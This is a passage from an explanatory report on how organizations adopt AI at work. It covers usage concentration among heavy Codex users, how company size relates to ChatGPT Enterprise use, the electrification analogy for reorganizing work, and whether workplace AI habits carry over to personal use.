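There is good evidence for this kind of concentration within occupations. Johnston and colleagues calculated Codex's share of tokens in two ways for people with employer accounts. They averaged each person's share, which counts everyone equally, and they calculated the share from everyone's combined tokens, which gives heavy users more weight.

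| Job | Codex's share for the average user | Codex's share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 26.8% | 88.3% |
| Legal workers | 1.9% | 17.6% |

To see how both figures can be true, imagine 100 engineers, of whom 27 use only Codex and 73 use only ChatGPT. The average share is 27 percent. If each ChatGPT user produces one unit of tokens and each Codex user produces 20, Codex accounts for 540 of the 613 units, or 88 percent. More generally, if *a* is the average share and *t* is the share of the total, then under this simplification each Codex user produces

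[*t* ÷ (1 − *t*)] ÷ [*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)]

times as many tokens as each ChatGPT user. That is about 21 times for engineers and 11 times for legal workers. Real people often use both products, so the true numbers will differ, but Codex clearly dominates the engineers' total because of a minority of them.

Codex is spreading faster among legal workers than among engineers, but from a very small base. At OpenAI's business customers, the number of legal workers using it each week grew 108-fold between February and June, compared with fivefold for engineers.

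### Which companies use AI most deeply?

A company's size and wealth predict whether it buys AI better than they predict how much its employees use it. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, matched ChatGPT Enterprise records up to March 2026 with the financial accounts of US public companies. Larger companies were more likely to have bought it, but had fewer active users and messages per employee. Large companies may be harder to reorganize, or they may buy AI from several suppliers, in which case OpenAI's records would cover only part of their use.

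Among people already using ChatGPT, none of the financial measures reliably predicted how many messages each person sent. Revenue, assets and number of employees all had little effect. The data didn't include things like training or managers' attitudes, which could matter more.

Differences between people at the same company were clearer. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user, while managers and executives sent fewer. Chatterji and colleagues counted messages only among people who were active that week. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* (2026) instead measured how many people use AI often, and found that 51 percent of leaders did in the second quarter, compared with 26 percent of employees who don't manage anyone. These findings could both be true if leaders are more likely to use AI but the junior employees who use it rely on it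 more.

Among companies in the study that had become customers by June 2025, total output tokens roughly quadrupled by March 2026, mostly through ordinary ChatGPT rather than Codex. Growth in use sped up in early 2026 among both old and new customers. Chatterji and colleagues take this as a sign that experience was not the only cause, and that something else, such as better products, affected all customers at once.

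### Electric motors in steam-powered factories

One argument for expecting more from workplaces is that they haven't reorganized around AI yet. In 1990 the economist Paul David described how American factories adopted electricity. As Johnston and colleagues summarize the history, many factories first replaced their central steam engine with a central electric motor and changed nothing else. The larger gains came when they put smaller motors around the building, which let them rearrange machines and change the order of the work. This took decades, partly because rebuilding a factory was expensive.

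On this view, a company that gives its bookkeepers a chatbot but still closes its accounts once a month has added a new tool without reorganizing the work. The bookkeepers may finish their part sooner but wait as long as before for missing receipts and a manager's approval. If an AI agent checked payments every day and asked for receipts immediately, much of the month-end rush could disappear.

Survey answers fit this account fairly well. In May 2026, 65 percent of employees at organizations using AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity, but only 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. In November, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reported that frequent users spent less time searching and writing, while most saw no change in collaboration or mental effort.

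Johnston and colleagues reply that reorganizing should be faster this time because software is much cheaper to rearrange than a factory. A team can try a new way of working and drop it within a week. The rapid spread of Codex inside OpenAI shows that this is possible, at least at a company that makes the tool. But a company must change more than its software. It must still decide who is responsible when an agent pays the wrong invoice, and it may need to convince auditors and customers too.

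The history of electricity also can't show that large gains from AI are coming, because supporters of any disappointing technology could say that companies haven't reorganized around it yet. A better test would compare similar teams with the same agent, only some of which had redesigned their work.

### Do people take these habits home?

These surveys and usage records don't show whether people who use AI heavily at work go on to use it more in private. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) comes closest, because it asked employed people who had used AI in the past week how they divided their use between work and personal tasks. Half used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks. The share was 38 percent among people with free accounts, 58 percent among those who paid for their own, and 76 percent among those whose employer paid. These figures don't show whether having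 an employer-paid account changes how people use AI at home.

Researchers could test this by giving agents to a random half of a company's employees and, with their consent, following both groups' private accounts for several months. Some knowledge would probably carry over. A bookkeeper who uses an agent at work already knows that it can read bank statements and what mistakes to look for. At home, though, they would still have to download the statements and perhaps pay for a subscription, just to make a budget once a year.
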